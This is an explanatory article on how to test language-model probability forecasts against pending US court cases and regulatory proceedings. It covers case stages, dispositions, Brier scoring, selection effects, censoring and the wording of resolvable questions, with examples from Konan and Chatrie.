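# Testing language model forecasts on pending court cases and regulatory proceedings

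## What it means to test a model on an undecided case

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to answer questions in ordinary prose. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People increasingly ask these models for forecasts, and testing those forecasts requires events whose outcomes nobody knows yet but anyone can look up later. Pending lawsuits, appeals and regulatory proceedings qualify because the court or agency usually issues a dated public document with the result when the case ends. A tester can therefore ask a model for a probability now, save the answer, and score it after the ruling.

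Such a test uses forecast questions, each about a future event, with a closing date and a fixed set of answers to which a forecaster assigns probabilities. On 20 February 2026, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open posted a question on whether the US Supreme Court would rule in *Watson v. Republican National Committee* that federal law overrides a Mississippi statute under which officials count some ballots that arrive after election day. The question was due to close on 1 July. For the Court's 2025–26 term, the site also ran a "SCOTUSbot" forecasting challenge, in which members of the public competed against language models that *The Economist* had questioned about the same cases.

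### One appeal, from filing to score

*U.S. Postal Service v. Konan*, which the Supreme Court decided in early 2026, is simple to follow from start to finish. Konan sued the Postal Service in a federal trial court for intentionally misdelivering mail. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, in New Orleans, allowed the suit to proceed. The Postal Service asked the Supreme Court to review that decision, and the Court agreed.

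Suppose a tester had chosen this case at this point. The question might be "Will the Supreme Court affirm the Fifth Circuit's judgment?" The tester writes resolution criteria, the rules that say which real-world events count as which answer (here, perhaps, "yes" only if the Court affirms in full). The tester also names a resolution source, the record that will settle the question. This would most obviously be the docket, a court's dated list of everything filed and ordered in a case. The model receives the question and any documents the tester supplies, and returns a probability, say, 30%. The tester stores it with a timestamp, which makes it a sealed forecast, one that is fixed and provably dated before the outcome is known.

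The Court split 5–4. According to Wermiel's *The bottom line* (2026), an explainer for the legal news site SCOTUSblog, the justices held that the law shields the Postal Service from such suits, vacated (wiped out) the Fifth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back for reconsideration. The Court did not affirm the judgment, so the answer is "no". With "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0, the forecast missed by 0.30. Squaring the miss gives a score of 0.09, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

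A single score of 0.09 is almost no evidence of the model's skill, since a forecaster who answered 0% without reading anything would have scored better. Testers need a run of cases to distinguish skill from luck. The wording of the question also mattered. If it had asked whether the Court would *reverse*, the tester would have needed a rule on whether vacating counts, even though the Postal Service had plainly won.

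### The stages of a civil case and of an appeal

A US civil case begins when a plaintiff files a complaint against a defendant. The guide to civil cases for journalists on the federal judiciary's website, U.S. Courts, describes the usual steps. The defendant generally has 21 days after receiving the complaint to answer it (60 or 90 if the defendant is the US government). Before answering, the defendant can file a motion to dismiss, arguing for example that the court has no jurisdiction or that the complaint describes nothing the law recognises as a wrong. If the judge doesn't dismiss the case, it moves to discovery, in which the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, arguing that no factual dispute needs one. The judge can grant all, part or none of the request. Any remaining claims go to trial,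 where the plaintiff has to show that they are more likely true than not.

The vast majority of lawsuits end before a verdict, through a judge's order or a settlement, and the parties can settle at any time, even while the jury is deliberating. So "Will the judge grant the motion to dismiss?" and "Will the plaintiff win?" are very different questions to ask a model, even on the same day about the same lawsuit. The judge's ruling on the motion answers the first question, but the second may stay open for years before the lawsuit ends in a private settlement.

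The loser in the trial court can normally appeal. According to U.S. Courts' *Appeals*, the appellant (the party bringing the appeal) files a written brief arguing that the trial court made an error, and the appellee files one defending the decision. A panel of three judges decides the case, in many cases after hearing oral argument, usually about 15 minutes a side. The judges announce the result later, and writing the opinion can take a few weeks or several months, according to the Judicial Learning Center, an educational site about the courts. The panel's decision is usually final, although the full court occasionally rehears a case ("en banc"), and the loser can petition the Supreme Court, which is free to refuse in nearly all cases. Federal agency decisions enter the same system, usually through a petition asking a court of appeals to review them.

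### How cases end

Lawyers use "disposition" to mean the formal way a case or appeal ends. Most of the definitions below follow the U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms*. The definition of "vacated" follows an explainer by Wermiel, and that of "dismissed as improvidently granted" follows his *Will the Supreme Court DIG it?* (2025).

| Disposition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Affirmed | The higher court upholds the lower court's decision, which stands. |
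| Reversed | The higher court sets the lower court's decision aside as wrong. |
| Vacated | The higher court cancels the lower court's judgment, which then has no validity. |
| Remanded | The higher court sends the case back down for further proceedings, often after reversing or vacating. |
| Dismissed | The court ends the case; "with prejudice" bars an identical later suit, "without prejudice" allows one. |
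| Settled | The parties resolve the dispute themselves, often for money and usually with no admission of fault. |
| Moot | The dispute has ended, or never really arose, so the court has nothing to rule on; strictly this is a reason for dismissal. |
| Dismissed as improvidently granted | The Supreme Court concludes that it should not have taken the case and drops it without deciding it. |

The difference between reversing and vacating is small. Wermiel quotes a privately published style guide to the Court's practice, according to which the justices reverse a judgment they think "absolutely wrong" and vacate one they think is less wrong. The Court vacated and remanded in *Konan*, while in *Ellingburg v. United States*, another recent case, it unanimously reversed and remanded. Both decisions favored the party that had lost in the lower court.

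Dismissals as improvidently granted are rare, with two or three a term in recent years, but they can come very late. The Supreme Court heard argument in *Laboratory Corporation of America Holdings v. Davis* in April 2025 and dismissed the case in June without deciding who won, so forecasts of the winner could not be scored.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A published prediction about a pending case may not support a measurement if it lacks a probability. After oral argument in *Chatrie v. United States*, a criminal case about police use of phone location data, the National Law Review gave the case materials to three commercial legal AI products and asked each to simulate the Court's decision. All three predicted reversal, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2, and the magazine published the predictions while the case was still pending. This was a real test on an undecided case,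 but the predicted vote counts didn't include probabilities. A product could predict a 5–4 vote with near certainty or with hardly any confidence, and readers couldn't tell which from the ruling.

A tester can assess a model's probabilities for two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the outcomes occur. For example, outcomes to which a model of Supreme Court votes gives 75% should occur about 75% of the time (Stiglitz, 2026, *The Predictable Court*). Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

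A forecaster can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose three of ten appeals end in reversal. One forecaster knows only that about 30% of such appeals succeed, and says 30% every time. That figure is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a class of cases, used here as a forecast that ignores the details of each case. The calibration is perfect, but there is no discrimination because the reversals got the same forecast as the affirmances. A second forecaster gives 90% to each of the three appeals that succeed and 80% to each of the seven that fail. The discrimination is perfect because every reversal ranks above every affirmance, but the calibration is very poor because none of the seven appeals given an 80% chance succeeded.

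The Brier score puts a single number on a set of forecasts. It is the mean squared difference between the probability given and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the probability given, and *o* is the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. We can calculate the score by hand for three recent Supreme Court cases. The third is the challenge to President Trump's tariffs, in which the Court affirmed the Federal Circuit. Each forecast gives the probability that the Court will affirm the court of appeals, and these probabilities are again made up.

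| Case | Probability of "affirm" | What the Court did | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs (*Learning Resources*) | 0.80 | Affirmed (1) | (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| *Ellingburg* | 0.60 | Reversed and remanded (0) | (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| *Konan* | 0.30 | Vacated and remanded (0) | (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 |

The squared errors sum to 0.49, for an average of about 0.16. Answering 50% to every question would average 0.25, so these forecasts did better than that. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A forecast of 0.95 on *Ellingburg* instead of 0.60 would have raised the average to 0.34, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

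The imaginary base-rate forecaster above scores 0.21, and the perfect ranker scores 0.45. The score therefore reflects both calibration and discrimination, and standard algebra can split it into parts.

### Forecasting and "legal judgment prediction"

Researchers began trying to predict judicial votes by computation in the 1940s and 1950s, and legal judgment prediction is now a large research field. Most studies use decided cases. A researcher removes the outcome from old judgments, gives a program some of the remaining text and counts how often it picks the right result. The court that decided the case often wrote that text too, and *ClassActionPrediction* (Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues, 2022) points out that courts word their summaries of the facts to support the decision. The paper instead uses plaintiffs' complaints from about 10,800 US class actions (suits that one plaintiff brings on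 behalf of many), with wins and losses almost evenly balanced. Its model got 63% right, compared with 53% for human legal experts.

*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) reports a count by Medvedeva and Mcbride, who found that only 12 of 171 papers claiming to predict court decisions did so.

In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021), Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues proposed calling the task *classifying* judgments when it uses text from after the decision and *forecasting* them when it uses only text from before it. They then ran both tasks on the same cases from the European Court of Human Rights. This court sends some complaints to the accused government, often years before judgment, with a summary of the applicant's account and a list of questions. The researchers trained three types of text classifier on these early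 documents and the same three on the facts sections of the final judgments, then tested each on a later year's cases. They measured performance with an F-score, which combines two kinds of error and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. For test years 2016 to 2019, classification scored between 0.75 and 0.92 and forecasting between 0.58 and 0.67.

In 2020 the gap vanished because classification fell to about 0.6. The researchers looked for a cause, found none and called the year an anomaly. In the other years, hindsight in the wording of the judgments may not explain the whole gap, because the judgments also give both sides of the case, while the early documents give only the applicant's. Still, the gap was wide and in the same direction in four of the five years, so accuracy on decided cases is poor evidence of how well a system would do on open ones.

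Unlike most of those small classifiers, a language model may have been trained on text that reveals the outcome it is asked to forecast. Its training data is supposed to end at a date called the knowledge cutoff. If a court ruled before that date, the data may include the ruling or news reports of it, and limiting the model's input to documents from before the ruling doesn't fix this. Information from after the forecast date can also reach the model through a web search that turns up the ruling. Any such route is called contamination, or "leakage" in many papers.

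Some researchers test forecasts on old cases while withholding later information, a method called backtesting. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, did this with 102,721 civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022. They made a new forecast at each filing, using the record up to that point, and excluded the document that recorded the outcome and everything else filed on or after its date. A backtest yields thousands of scored forecasts at once, but their reliability depends on how well the later information is withheld. Testing on an undecided case avoids the risk of revealing the ruling, because there isn't one yet.

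### What courts offer, and where they are awkward

Courts are attractive for this purpose because their rulings are public and dated, their records are extensive, and new cases keep coming. In U.S. federal civil cases, the complaint and virtually all related filings are available through PACER, the judiciary's online records system. The European Court of Human Rights alone sent 7,681 applications to governments in 2020.

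The first drawback is that a tester may wait years for an answer, and cases still undecided at scoring drop out of the sample (this is called censoring). The second is that the parties can settle at any time, often without any public record of the settlement, let alone its terms. Many outcomes also don't fit a yes-or-no question. In the sample that Lera and colleagues collected, plaintiffs lost 44% of cases and won 22%, and 34% settled. They treated settlement as a third outcome. Semo and colleagues used only two outcomes and counted every settlement as a win for the plaintiff, and settlements made up nearly half of their data. If a model predicted a win for the plaintiff and the case settled, the forecast would therefore be correct under Semo's scheme but not under Lera's.

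## Choosing which proceedings to include

Parties settle most ordinary lawsuits but rarely settle a case that the Supreme Court has agreed to hear, so settlements are a bigger problem for tests that use ordinary lawsuits. Pools of cases also differ in how many outcomes they produce each year, how long those outcomes take, how good the public record is and how one-sided the results are. One-sided results can make a model look more skilled than it is. In the year to September 2025, the federal appeals courts reversed in only 7.9% of the appeals they decided on the merits, according to U.S. Courts. A forecaster who gave each of those appeals an 8% chance of reversal, knowing nothing about the individual cases, would have a Brier score of about 0.07.

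### Court cases

The table compares the main pools of cases in the US federal courts. The Supreme Court's caseload is for the 2024–25 term and comes from the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026). The average wait for its rulings is SCOTUSblog's figure for 2022–23. The lower courts' numbers cover the year to September 2025, and the durations come from U.S. Courts' table on appeals and its *Table C-5. U.S. District Courts*.

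| Pool | Yearly supply | Time to outcome | Public record | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court cases decided after argument | 68 | About 4 months from argument | Court website, with briefs and transcripts | Lower court's judgment reversed or vacated |
| Federal appeals decided on the merits | 24,318 | Median 9.9 months from notice of appeal | Court websites and PACER | Lower court's decision stands |
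| Trial-court motions | No national count | Weeks to more than six months | PACER | Depends on the type of motion |
| Whole civil suits | 355,243 ended | Median 15.6 months, a misleading figure | PACER, but settlement terms are usually private | Ends before trial |

The Supreme Court has the most convenient calendar, because it normally decides every case argued in a term by about the start of July. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court set to release 35 rulings by July as arguments end* reported that 35 rulings were still to come when arguments ended in spring 2026. A tester who started then could expect all 35 outcomes within about ten weeks. But the Court issues fewer than 70 rulings a year, which is a small sample. The sample is also unusual, because the justices choose their cases from around 4,000 filings a year, and by some estimates about 70% of those they take involve a legal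 question on which lower courts appear to disagree.

Federal appeals courts decide more than 350 times as many cases. They resolve about three-quarters of them on the written briefs alone, usually within days of the case reaching the judges. For the 5,798 appeals that judges decided after oral argument, the median wait was 3.2 months, which is short enough for a test that must finish within a year. The median time for the whole process in the year to June 2026 ranged from 5.8 months in the Eighth Circuit, based in St. Louis, to 15.9 months in the Second, based in New York, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary*.

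Reversal rates vary too, from 3.9% in federal prisoners' petitions to 11.5% in civil appeals between private parties. These official rates need checking before use as base rates, because the judiciary counts a decision that affirms in part and reverses in part as affirmed, and because single events can distort a year's figures. In the D.C. Circuit, U.S. Courts recorded reversals in 153 of 176 criminal appeals, or 87%, compared with 7.5% nationally. The likely cause is the presidential pardons of January 2025, which ended the cases of Capitol riot defendants while their appeals were open.

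Keeping only the appeals that produce a published, precedential opinion (3,420 in the year) selects cases using information from after the forecast date, because nobody knows for certain while an appeal is pending whether the judges will publish. Some testers may prefer this filter because published opinions are easier to find and raise more interesting legal questions.

Motions in the trial courts are decided sooner than whole lawsuits, and the ruling normally appears on the docket as a dated order. Motions are hard to find, though, because the judiciary's regular tables count cases rather than motions. One exception is U.S. Courts' *CJRA Appendix A*, which counts each judge's motions that have waited more than six months for a ruling. A tester can use it to find courts with many overdue motions, but a sample from that backlog would leave out motions that judges decide promptly.

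Whole lawsuits are plentiful, with 359,059 federal civil cases filed in the year to June 2026, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. But hardly any district has a median close to the 15.6 months in the table. Northern Florida alone accounted for 148,428 of the 355,243 cases that ended, with a median of 47.7 months, because it handled the mass litigation over 3M's military earplugs. In most other districts the median was well under a year. Another U.S. Courts series shows the national median falling from 18.2 months in 2024 to 7.0 in 2025, too large a drop to be explained by judges handling ordinary suits faster. A tester planning a closing date should therefore look up the median for the particular district and type of case.

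Only 1,462 of these suits, about 0.4%, ended during trial, while 52,285 ended without any court action. The median time from filing to the first day of a civil trial was 34.8 months, according to U.S. Courts' *Table T-3. U.S. District Courts*. If a test used trial verdicts in newly filed cases, it would take about three years for half of those cases to reach trial.

### Regulatory proceedings

Agencies add several kinds of open question, and some come with a legal or official clock, which courts seldom have.

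| Proceeding | Clock | Public record | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rule | Comment period, often 30–60 days; usually no deadline for the final rule | Federal Register and Regulations.gov | A final rule, often amended, months or years later |
| US merger review | 30 days for most deals; longer if the agency demands more information | None for most deals, because filings are confidential | No challenge |
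| US enforcement action | Usually none | Agency announcements and dockets | Settlement, often announced with the charges |
| US new drug application | Target of 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs; for new active ingredients the count starts 60 days after submission | FDA database of approved drugs | Approval |
| EU merger review | 25 working days, extendable to 35; an in-depth review adds at least 90 | European Commission's case register | Clearance without conditions in the first phase |

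Drug approvals and EU mergers are the easiest to schedule, since a tester can look up or calculate the expected decision date. However, there are only around 50 new drugs and several hundred notified EU mergers a year, and most decisions are approvals. US merger reviews are more numerous, but the public usually learns of one only if the companies disclose it or the agency objects. In enforcement actions, an agency may announce the charges and the settlement on the same day, which leaves no public period in which to forecast the result.

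Federal rulemakings are well documented in public but slow to resolve. On 19 January 2023, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a ban on most noncompete clauses, which stop workers from joining a competitor. It published the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and accepted public comments until 19 April. The commissioners approved a final rule on 23 April 2024, fifteen months after the proposal, with an effective date of 4 September. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside on 20 August, and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025. A question about whether the agency would adopt the rule therefore resolves "yes", while one about whether the ban would take effect on schedule resolves "no".

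Agencies also adjudicate, meaning they decide disputes involving particular companies or people. *The Rediscovered Stages of Agency Adjudication* (2022) argues that agencies finish the vast majority of these matters through inspections, conferences and other informal steps, and that only a few go on to a hearing. A tester who draws cases from an agency's hearing docket gets the disputes that the informal steps did not resolve.

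Appeals from agency decisions to the federal courts take longer than most appeals, with a median of 13.7 months according to U.S. Courts. Judges reversed in 6.2% of the 2,454 they decided. The category is less useful for testing forecasts about regulation than its size suggests, because immigration cases dominate it and more than half of the decisions came from the Ninth Circuit. The D.C. Circuit, which hears many of the major challenges to federal regulation, decided only 86 of the appeals.

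### How far ordinary lawsuits can be forecast

The backtest by Lera and colleagues is the best guide to what a tester can expect from ordinary civil suits. The researchers randomly sampled 102,721 cases from federal and state courts in 12 states, with a total of 835,190 filings and orders. At each filing, their system estimated the probabilities that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle.

A language model prepared the data, and a set of boosted decision trees made the forecasts. The language model read each document, answered a fixed set of questions about matters such as the area of law, the types of parties, the relief sought and the status of any motions, and wrote a summary of up to 500 characters. Separate software converted the documents and summaries into numerical form, which the researchers used to find the earlier cases most similar to each filing and record how often plaintiffs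 had won them. In total, each document had 98 features. Boosted decision trees are a standard statistical method that adds together the results of hundreds of small flowcharts, each fitted to reduce the errors left by the ones before, so the results don't show how well a chatbot would forecast from the same docket.

The researchers cut off each record before the outcome and took two other precautions against using later information. They calculated the results of similar cases and the track records of judges and law firms only from cases that had ended before the case in question began. They also trained the system on the earliest 80% of cases by starting date and tested it on the latest 20% (20,545 cases).

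The system predicted the correct outcome for 61% of the test documents. Always predicting settlement, the most common outcome in the test set, would have been right for 45%. A simpler version, without the text comparisons or the information on judges and law firms, reached 58%, so most of the gain over that baseline came from basic facts about the case. When the researchers trained the system on data from some states and tested it on data from others, accuracy fell to 54%.

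A small group of cases was very predictable, which the average does not show. When the system gave the plaintiff more than a 90% chance of winning, it was right 97% of the time. When it was equally confident that the plaintiff would lose, it was right 95% of the time. Only about one document in twenty received a forecast this confident. For forecasts in the middle of the range, the system was right about half the time.

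These percentages are shares of documents, not of cases. The test cases averaged seven documents each, and a case with many documents affects the result more than a case with few. Some of the forecasts were also made late in a case, since one feature records whether a filing shows the case as "pending settlement". A tester who asks one question per case, soon after the complaint, should expect a different percentage.

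To compare types of cases, Lera and colleagues used entropy, which measures how widely a forecast spreads its probability across the outcomes:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With three outcomes, entropy is 0 when one gets 100% and about 1.10 when each gets a third. A forecast of 70%, 20% and 10% has an entropy of about 0.80. Entropy was by far the lowest in tort cases, which are mostly claims over injuries and other harm, and highest in property, intellectual property and business disputes. It was lower in state cases than in federal ones, and higher in cases with a company on either side than in cases between individuals. These comparisons come from a regression that holds the other recorded characteristics fixed. They describe the system's confidence, which is a reasonable guide to predictability only if that confidence was equally justified in each area.

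The outcome labels are a bigger problem. Many parties settle privately and then file a dismissal, and the researchers had to count those cases as losses for the plaintiff. That helps explain why only 34% of their cases were recorded as settled, while an earlier study of two federal districts put the rate at about two-thirds. Some of the confident "loss" forecasts that were scored as correct may have been for cases in which the defendant paid. The same problem affects any attempt to score whole lawsuits from the docket, and the next section explains how to word questions to limit it.

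### Why the cases that go to judgment are unusual

Settlement also changes which cases are left for a judge or jury to decide. In 1984, George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that parties tend to settle clear cases and litigate uncertain ones. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains their model and reviews four decades of evidence on it.

In the model, each case lies somewhere on a line, according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. The plaintiff wins if the case falls on one side of the standard and loses if it falls on the other. Both sides know where the standard is, but each estimates the position of the case with some error. They go to trial if:

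$$P_p - P_d > \frac{C - S}{J}$$

Here *P<sub>p</sub>* and *P<sub>d</sub>* are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win. *C* is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, *S* is their combined cost of settling, and *J* is the amount at stake. The two sides go to trial when the plaintiff's estimate is higher than the defendant's and the difference, multiplied by the amount at stake, is more than a settlement would save them.

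Suppose $1 million is at stake and a trial would cost the two sides $200,000 more than settling, so the threshold is 20 percentage points. The plaintiff's lawyers think the case falls exactly on the standard, which gives their client a 50% chance of winning. The defendant's lawyers place it one standard deviation lower, which gives the plaintiff a 16% chance. The gap is 34 points, so the case goes to trial. In a second case, the claim is much weaker, and each side places it two standard deviations lower than it placed the first. They disagree about the facts as much as before, but their estimates are now about 2% and 0.1%. The gap is only about 2 points, so they settle.

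The article's well-known prediction that plaintiffs will win half of all trials holds only in the limit, as both sides' predictions become almost perfect, and only if they have equal amounts at stake. Priest and Klein thought American courts were close to that limit because about 1% of cases went to trial and they inferred that the rest settled, but judges dispose of many cases on motions. Klerman and Lee put the US settlement rate at about two-thirds, and note that it is often 20% or lower in other countries. Most studies of trials find that the plaintiffs' win rate isn't 50%. The low reversal rate in federal appeals is also hard to reconcile with a general rule of even odds, though many appellants, especially prisoners, have far more to lose than the other side and may appeal even when their chances are slim.

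The broader claim, that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, has held up much better. In one study described by Klerman and Lee (2014) in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, medical experts reviewed malpractice claims, including those that had settled. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. But the cases that go to trial aren't necessarily the uncertain ones. If doctors know better than patients whether they made a mistake, those at fault will tend to settle and those who go to trial will tend to win. One study of New York City cases found little or no selection by value. Klerman and Lee also argue that selection is only partial, so win rates at trial can still reveal something about the law.

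Stiglitz tested the idea on the Supreme Court's 2024–25 term using probabilities from a language model trained on the Court's records. Observed win rates can mislead here, because an even win rate could mean that half the cases were certain wins and the other half certain losses. The forecast probabilities of reversal instead clustered somewhat above one half, with a mean of 0.65, and few cases were near-certain losers. Stiglitz attributes the upward shift to the justices' habit of taking cases they want to reverse. The test covered only 56 cases, so it offers limited support for the idea.

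Scores from contested trials and from all filed lawsuits therefore measure performance on different tasks. If each side in a contested case has a roughly even chance of winning, even a good forecasting model will give many forecasts near 50% and get a Brier score near 0.25. The same model could score far better on a docket made up mostly of debt collection cases.

Restricting a test to cases that end in a judgment doesn't isolate the hard ones either. Lera and colleagues found that settlement was most common at low to intermediate entropy, where more than half of the documents came from cases that settled. The share was about a quarter among the most predictable documents and a third among the least predictable. Part of this pattern comes from how entropy is calculated, since a near-certain forecast usually predicts a win or a loss. But many clear cases probably end in a judgment because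 the defendant never responds. A tester who wants hard cases should therefore require that both sides contested the claim, and check this before making the forecast.

### Random dockets or famous cases

The simplest way to build a test is to choose cases from the news. These cases have readable summaries, expert commentary and sometimes a betting market for comparison. But this method gives the tester a lot of freedom, because nobody can tell which other cases might have been included. A model may also do well on a famous case by repeating lawyers' published commentary, a useful skill that won't help with an obscure contract suit.

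Famous cases can be easier to forecast than others, so choosing them doesn't guarantee a demanding test. The Supreme Court tends to release its most contentious decisions in June, and Stiglitz's model was right about 90% of the cases decided that month, compared with 82% for the whole term. It correctly forecast eight of the nine cases that the justices decided 6–3, often along ideological lines, but only six of the ten they decided 7–2. These samples are small.

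Sampling a docket at random lets testers generalize their results to that docket and keeps them from choosing cases a model is likely to get right. But many of the cases will be routine, with little in the record and outcomes that mostly go one way. The mix of cases can also change quickly. TRAC, a data research organization that tracks federal court records, reported in *Civil Filings for March 2026* that petitions by immigration detainees challenging their detention rose 8,528% in a year. A random sample from spring 2026 would therefore contain many more detention cases than one from spring 2025, and a model's score might change between the two only because the mix of cases did.

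A sample of all the cases open on a given day will contain a larger share of long cases than a sample of new filings. Suppose a court receives equal numbers of suits that last six months and suits that last three years. On an ordinary day, about 86% of its open cases will be three-year suits, because each stays open six times as long. Long cases tend to be harder to forecast, so a sample of open cases is a harder test.

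A good compromise is to divide the docket into types, such as contract, employment and patent cases, and draw cases at random from each. This keeps the common types from crowding out the rest, and testers can reweight the results to match the full docket. Whichever method they choose, testers should publish the selection rule and the list of cases before collecting forecasts. "Every appeal argued in the Fourth Circuit in January 2027" is a good rule because outsiders can check that no case is missing.

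### Cases that are still open at scoring time

Even a perfect random sample can give a misleading score if the tester counts only the cases that have ended. Suppose a test begins with 100 cases. Sixty are easy, and the model's mean Brier score on them is 0.08. Forty are hard, with a mean of 0.24. By the scoring date all the easy cases have ended, but only ten of the hard ones have. The score on the finished cases is:

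$$\frac{60 \times 0.08 + 10 \times 0.24}{70} \approx 0.103$$

If the tester had waited for all 100, it would have been:

$$\frac{60 \times 0.08 + 40 \times 0.24}{100} = 0.144$$

The forecasts are the same in both calculations. Censoring alone made the model look much better than it was.

Real lawsuits probably behave somewhat like this. Lera and colleagues found that average entropy rose from about 0.77 in the earliest documents to about 0.88 in the latest, but the rise disappeared when they compared cases of the same final length. Cases that lasted longer were harder to forecast from the first filing onward, and additional documents did not sharpen the forecasts. Their sample leaves out cases still pending, so their 61% may be somewhat too high as an estimate for all filed suits.

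An early score can also be too low. Stiglitz's model did best on the cases decided in June, so anyone who scored it at the end of May would have underestimated its accuracy for the term. Testers therefore can't assume that an early score is too high and simply lower it.

Giving every question a deadline, as in "Will the judge grant the motion to dismiss by 31 March 2027?", ensures that it has an answer by a known date. But "no" then covers both a denied motion and one still awaiting a ruling, so a model can score well just by predicting delays. Adding a separate answer for "no ruling by the deadline" distinguishes the two, though the test still measures forecasts of timing along with forecasts of how judges will rule.

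A tester can also fix the group of cases at the start and delay the final score until all or nearly all of them have ended. This works well for a Supreme Court term and tolerably for appeals that judges have already heard, but for whole lawsuits it can take years. At the end of June 2026, U.S. Courts counted 125,478 federal civil cases that were more than three years old, 26.2% of those pending. By the time such cases end, the developer may have withdrawn the model. A tester who has to publish sooner should report how many cases remain open and what the model forecast for them.

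Weighting the finished cases gives an answer before the rest have ended. In the example, only a quarter of the hard cases have ended, so the tester counts each of those ten four times, which returns the score to 0.144. The tester has to know which cases are hard before seeing the results, perhaps from the type of case or the court, and has to assume that the ten finished hard cases resemble the thirty unfinished ones. If the mean Brier score on those thirty were 0.30 instead of 0.24, the correct figure would be 0.162, and the tester could not have found this by weighting the finished cases. The weighted score is also noisier, because ten cases now carry 40% of the weight. By a standard approximation, the 70 finished cases give only about as much precision as 45 equally weighted ones.

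## Writing questions that a ruling can settle

Most forecast questions have fewer possible answers than a court has ways to end a case. The question writer therefore has to decide beforehand which answer each possible ending counts as. Otherwise someone must decide after the ruling, when they may already know which choice favors the model.

### The parts of a question

A complete question names the case and its docket number, the court or agency that will decide it, the event that counts, the resolution source and the deadline. It also includes a rule for resolving the question if the case ends any other way. The table shows how a tester might have written one in May 2026 for *Chatrie v. United States*, the phone-location case that the National Law Review gave to three legal AI products.

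| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Case | *Chatrie v. United States*, No. 25-112 |
| Deciding body | Supreme Court of the United States |
| Event | The Court reverses or vacates the Fourth Circuit's judgment, in whole or in part |
| Resolution source | The final paragraph of the Court's opinion or, if there is no opinion, the order on its docket |
| Deadline | 31 July 2026, midnight in Washington |
| Other endings | "No" if the Court affirms (even by a tied vote), dismisses the case, vacates only because the case is moot, or has not ruled by the deadline. A later rehearing doesn't change the answer. |

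The tester has to know what the court has agreed to decide before defining the event. SCOTUSblog's *Chatrie v. United States* lists the two issues that Chatrie's petition raised. The first was whether the police had violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The second was whether to apply the exclusionary rule, under which courts throw out illegally obtained evidence. But the U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *Okello T. Chatrie, Petitioner v. United States* (2025), shows that the justices granted the petition "limited to Question 1". A tester who read only the petition might have asked whether the justices would throw out the evidence, an issue they had already declined to take up.

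The resolution source should be the court's own document, because lawyers often describe rulings loosely. The Court vacated the judgment in *Chatrie*, but the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* and the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* both say the Court reversed it. A newspaper report, the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court finds geofence warrants constitute a search under Fourth Amendment*, describes the outcome correctly. Testers should also save a copy of the ruling, since the Court later replaces the opinions on its website with edited versions.

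A deadline needs a specific date, because "by the end of the term" is ambiguous. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Opinions of the Court* defines the 2025–26 term as running until 4 October 2026, but the main run of rulings finished on 30 June. The Court issued five more between 24 August and 25 September. A deadline close to the expected ruling is also risky. The Court decided *Watson*, the case about late-arriving ballots, on 29 June, only two days before the Good Judgment Open question on it was due to close.

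### Grading the predictions in *Chatrie*

After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to hand over data on phones that had been near the building at the time. Google identified three users, including Okello Chatrie. The trial judge found the warrant unconstitutional but allowed the evidence under the good-faith exception, which generally lets prosecutors use evidence that officers gathered in honest reliance on a warrant. Chatrie pleaded guilty, reserved his right to appeal the evidence ruling, and received a 141-month sentence, according to the Defender Services Office's *SCOTUS Holds Execution of Geofence Warrant is a Search Under Fourth Amendment* (2026).

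The Supreme Court ruled for Chatrie 6–3 on 29 June 2026, twelve days after the National Law Review published the predictions. Justice Kagan, writing for five justices in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), concluded that police conducted a search when they obtained his location data. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons. The majority left it to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid, and so whether the search was lawful. The formal judgment, *Okello T. Chatrie v. United States* (2026), vacates the Fourth Circuit's judgment and remands the case.

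All three products had predicted that the Court would reverse. Whether they were right depends on the question a grader puts to them.

| Wording | Answer from the ruling | Grade for the three predictions |
|---|---|---|
| "Reversed" | No, if the word has its formal meaning; yes, if vacating counts | All wrong, or all right |
| "Chatrie wins" | Yes, if winning means defeating the judgment below; unsettled, if it means escaping his conviction | All right, or no grade yet |
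| "A search occurred" | Yes | All right, if a predicted reversal implies a search |
| "Evidence suppressed" | Not by this ruling; the final answer depends on later proceedings | All wrong or no grade yet, if a predicted reversal implies suppression; otherwise there is no prediction to grade |

If one of the products had also put a 90% probability on "reversed", its Brier score for the case would be 0.81 under the formal meaning of the word and 0.01 if vacating counts as reversing.

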